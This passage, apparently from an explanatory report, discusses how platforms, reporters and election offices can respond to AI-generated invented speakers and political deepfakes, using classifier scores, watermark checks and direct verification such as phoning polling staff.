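Platforms are in the best position to detect invented speakers because they can combine all the evidence, including private data about the accounts. They should treat a classifier's score as a reason to investigate, not as grounds for removal. In the example with a million profiles, reviewing all 10,940 flagged accounts would take about 180 hours at a minute each, while removing them automatically would take down the accounts of nearly 10,000 real people. Platforms can also act without proving that a face is artificial. YouTube told The New York Times that it was terminating avatar channels that broke its rules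 on spam and deceptive practices.

Reporters can check a file for a watermark and search for other accounts that use the same captions or faces, as the Times did. They can also ask the campaign to put them in touch with the nurse. File checks matter most when a fake is realistic. In *Scrutinizing the Many Faces of Political Deepfakes*, Wack, Walker and colleagues (2025) classified 70 political deepfakes from the 2024 presidential election and found that only about 22 percent were realistic. The rest were obvious fantasies, such as a candidate drawn as a superhero, so viewers would learn little from a detector.

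Election offices have few specialists and may have to respond within minutes. If they see a video of a closed polling station, they can phone the staff there, which is quicker and more reliable than analysing the file. Network Rail made a similar check in December 2025, when an AI-generated image of a badly damaged bridge in Lancaster, England, led it to stop trains until it had inspected the bridge, delaying 32 services. Kamali and colleagues cite this as an example of how a false image can disrupt public services. Election officials would usually have nothing to check if an invented nurse praised a candidate, because she would be making no claim about the voting process.
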